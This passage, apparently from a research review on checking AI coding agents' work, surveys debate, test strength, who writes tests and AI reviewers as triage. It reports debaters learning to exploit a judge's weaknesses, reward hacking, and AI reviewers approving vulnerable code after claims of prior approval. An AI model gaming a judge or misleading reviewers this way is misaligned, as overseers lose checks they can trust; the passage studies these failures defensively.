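Other recent work on debate, which Carro and colleagues summarise, has had mixed results. Debate helps most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks, and otherwise doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Of two 2026 studies that used debate to train models, one found that the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and the other found less reward hacking than with ordinary AI feedback. Carro and colleagues' experiments didn't test whether debate suits code review better than factual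 questions, but it might, because a critic can often prove its point by giving an input that makes the program fail.

### Making the work easier to review

Teams can also change what reviewers have to check, and the most familiar suggestion is to make each change smaller. *An Insight into Security Code Review with LLMs* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on 534 files in which human reviewers had found security defects. The two best, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4, were more likely to identify the defect in shorter files. This fits the finding that human reviewers at Chromium OS caught fewer defects in changes spread over more directories. But neither study compared reviews of the same change before and after it was split. Splitting a change could also hide faults in how its parts work together.

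The evidence for stronger tests is better. Zhou planted each of four errors twice, once with a test that exposed it and once with a test that didn't. The automatic checks stopped all four errors with the first kind of test and none with the second. Shen and colleagues report that the stricter SWE-ABS tests reject 18.6% of 14,446 patches that had passed the original benchmark. As in OpenAI's audits, some of these rejections were unfair. The researchers first labelled 60 patches wrong, then later decided that eight were correct.

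Who writes the tests also matters. Zietsman cites a 2025 study in which tests written by language models repeated those models' error patterns. An agent that misunderstands a task will probably write tests that contain the same misunderstanding. A person or a different model should therefore write at least some of the tests, preferably from the original request and without looking at the agent's code.

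The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to tell the AI reviewer what a change is for. In the study by Yu, Liang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 did best with instructions that included the author's description of the change and asked it to reason step by step. In Song's experiment, the two weaker outside reviewers scored slightly higher without the original requirements, and the strongest scored about the same either way. Song did not test whether these small differences could be due to chance.

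The source of the information probably matters too. A reviewer can learn what to check from the request of the person who wanted the change, but an agent's assurance that its work is correct may discourage checking. Similarly, Zhou's reviewer keeps no memory of earlier submissions because previous research found that claims of prior approval made AI reviewers more likely to approve vulnerable code.

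AI reviewers may be most useful for deciding where people should spend their time. If 1,000 patches arrived, 167 of them wrong, and Opus 5.5 at medium effort performed as it did on the Django patches, it would reject about 136, 88 of them wrong. People who read only the rejected patches would see 53% of the wrong patches while reading 14% of the total. As a rough comparison on very different data, Kamei and colleagues' defect predictors found 35% of defect-introducing changes with 20% of the inspection effort.

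The other 79 wrong patches would be among the 864 that Opus accepted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean AI review as a guarantee. A team could guard against this by having people carefully read a random tenth of the accepted patches. About eight of those 86 patches would be wrong. Even reviewers who missed half of them would find about four, so the team would learn that Opus was accepting wrong patches.
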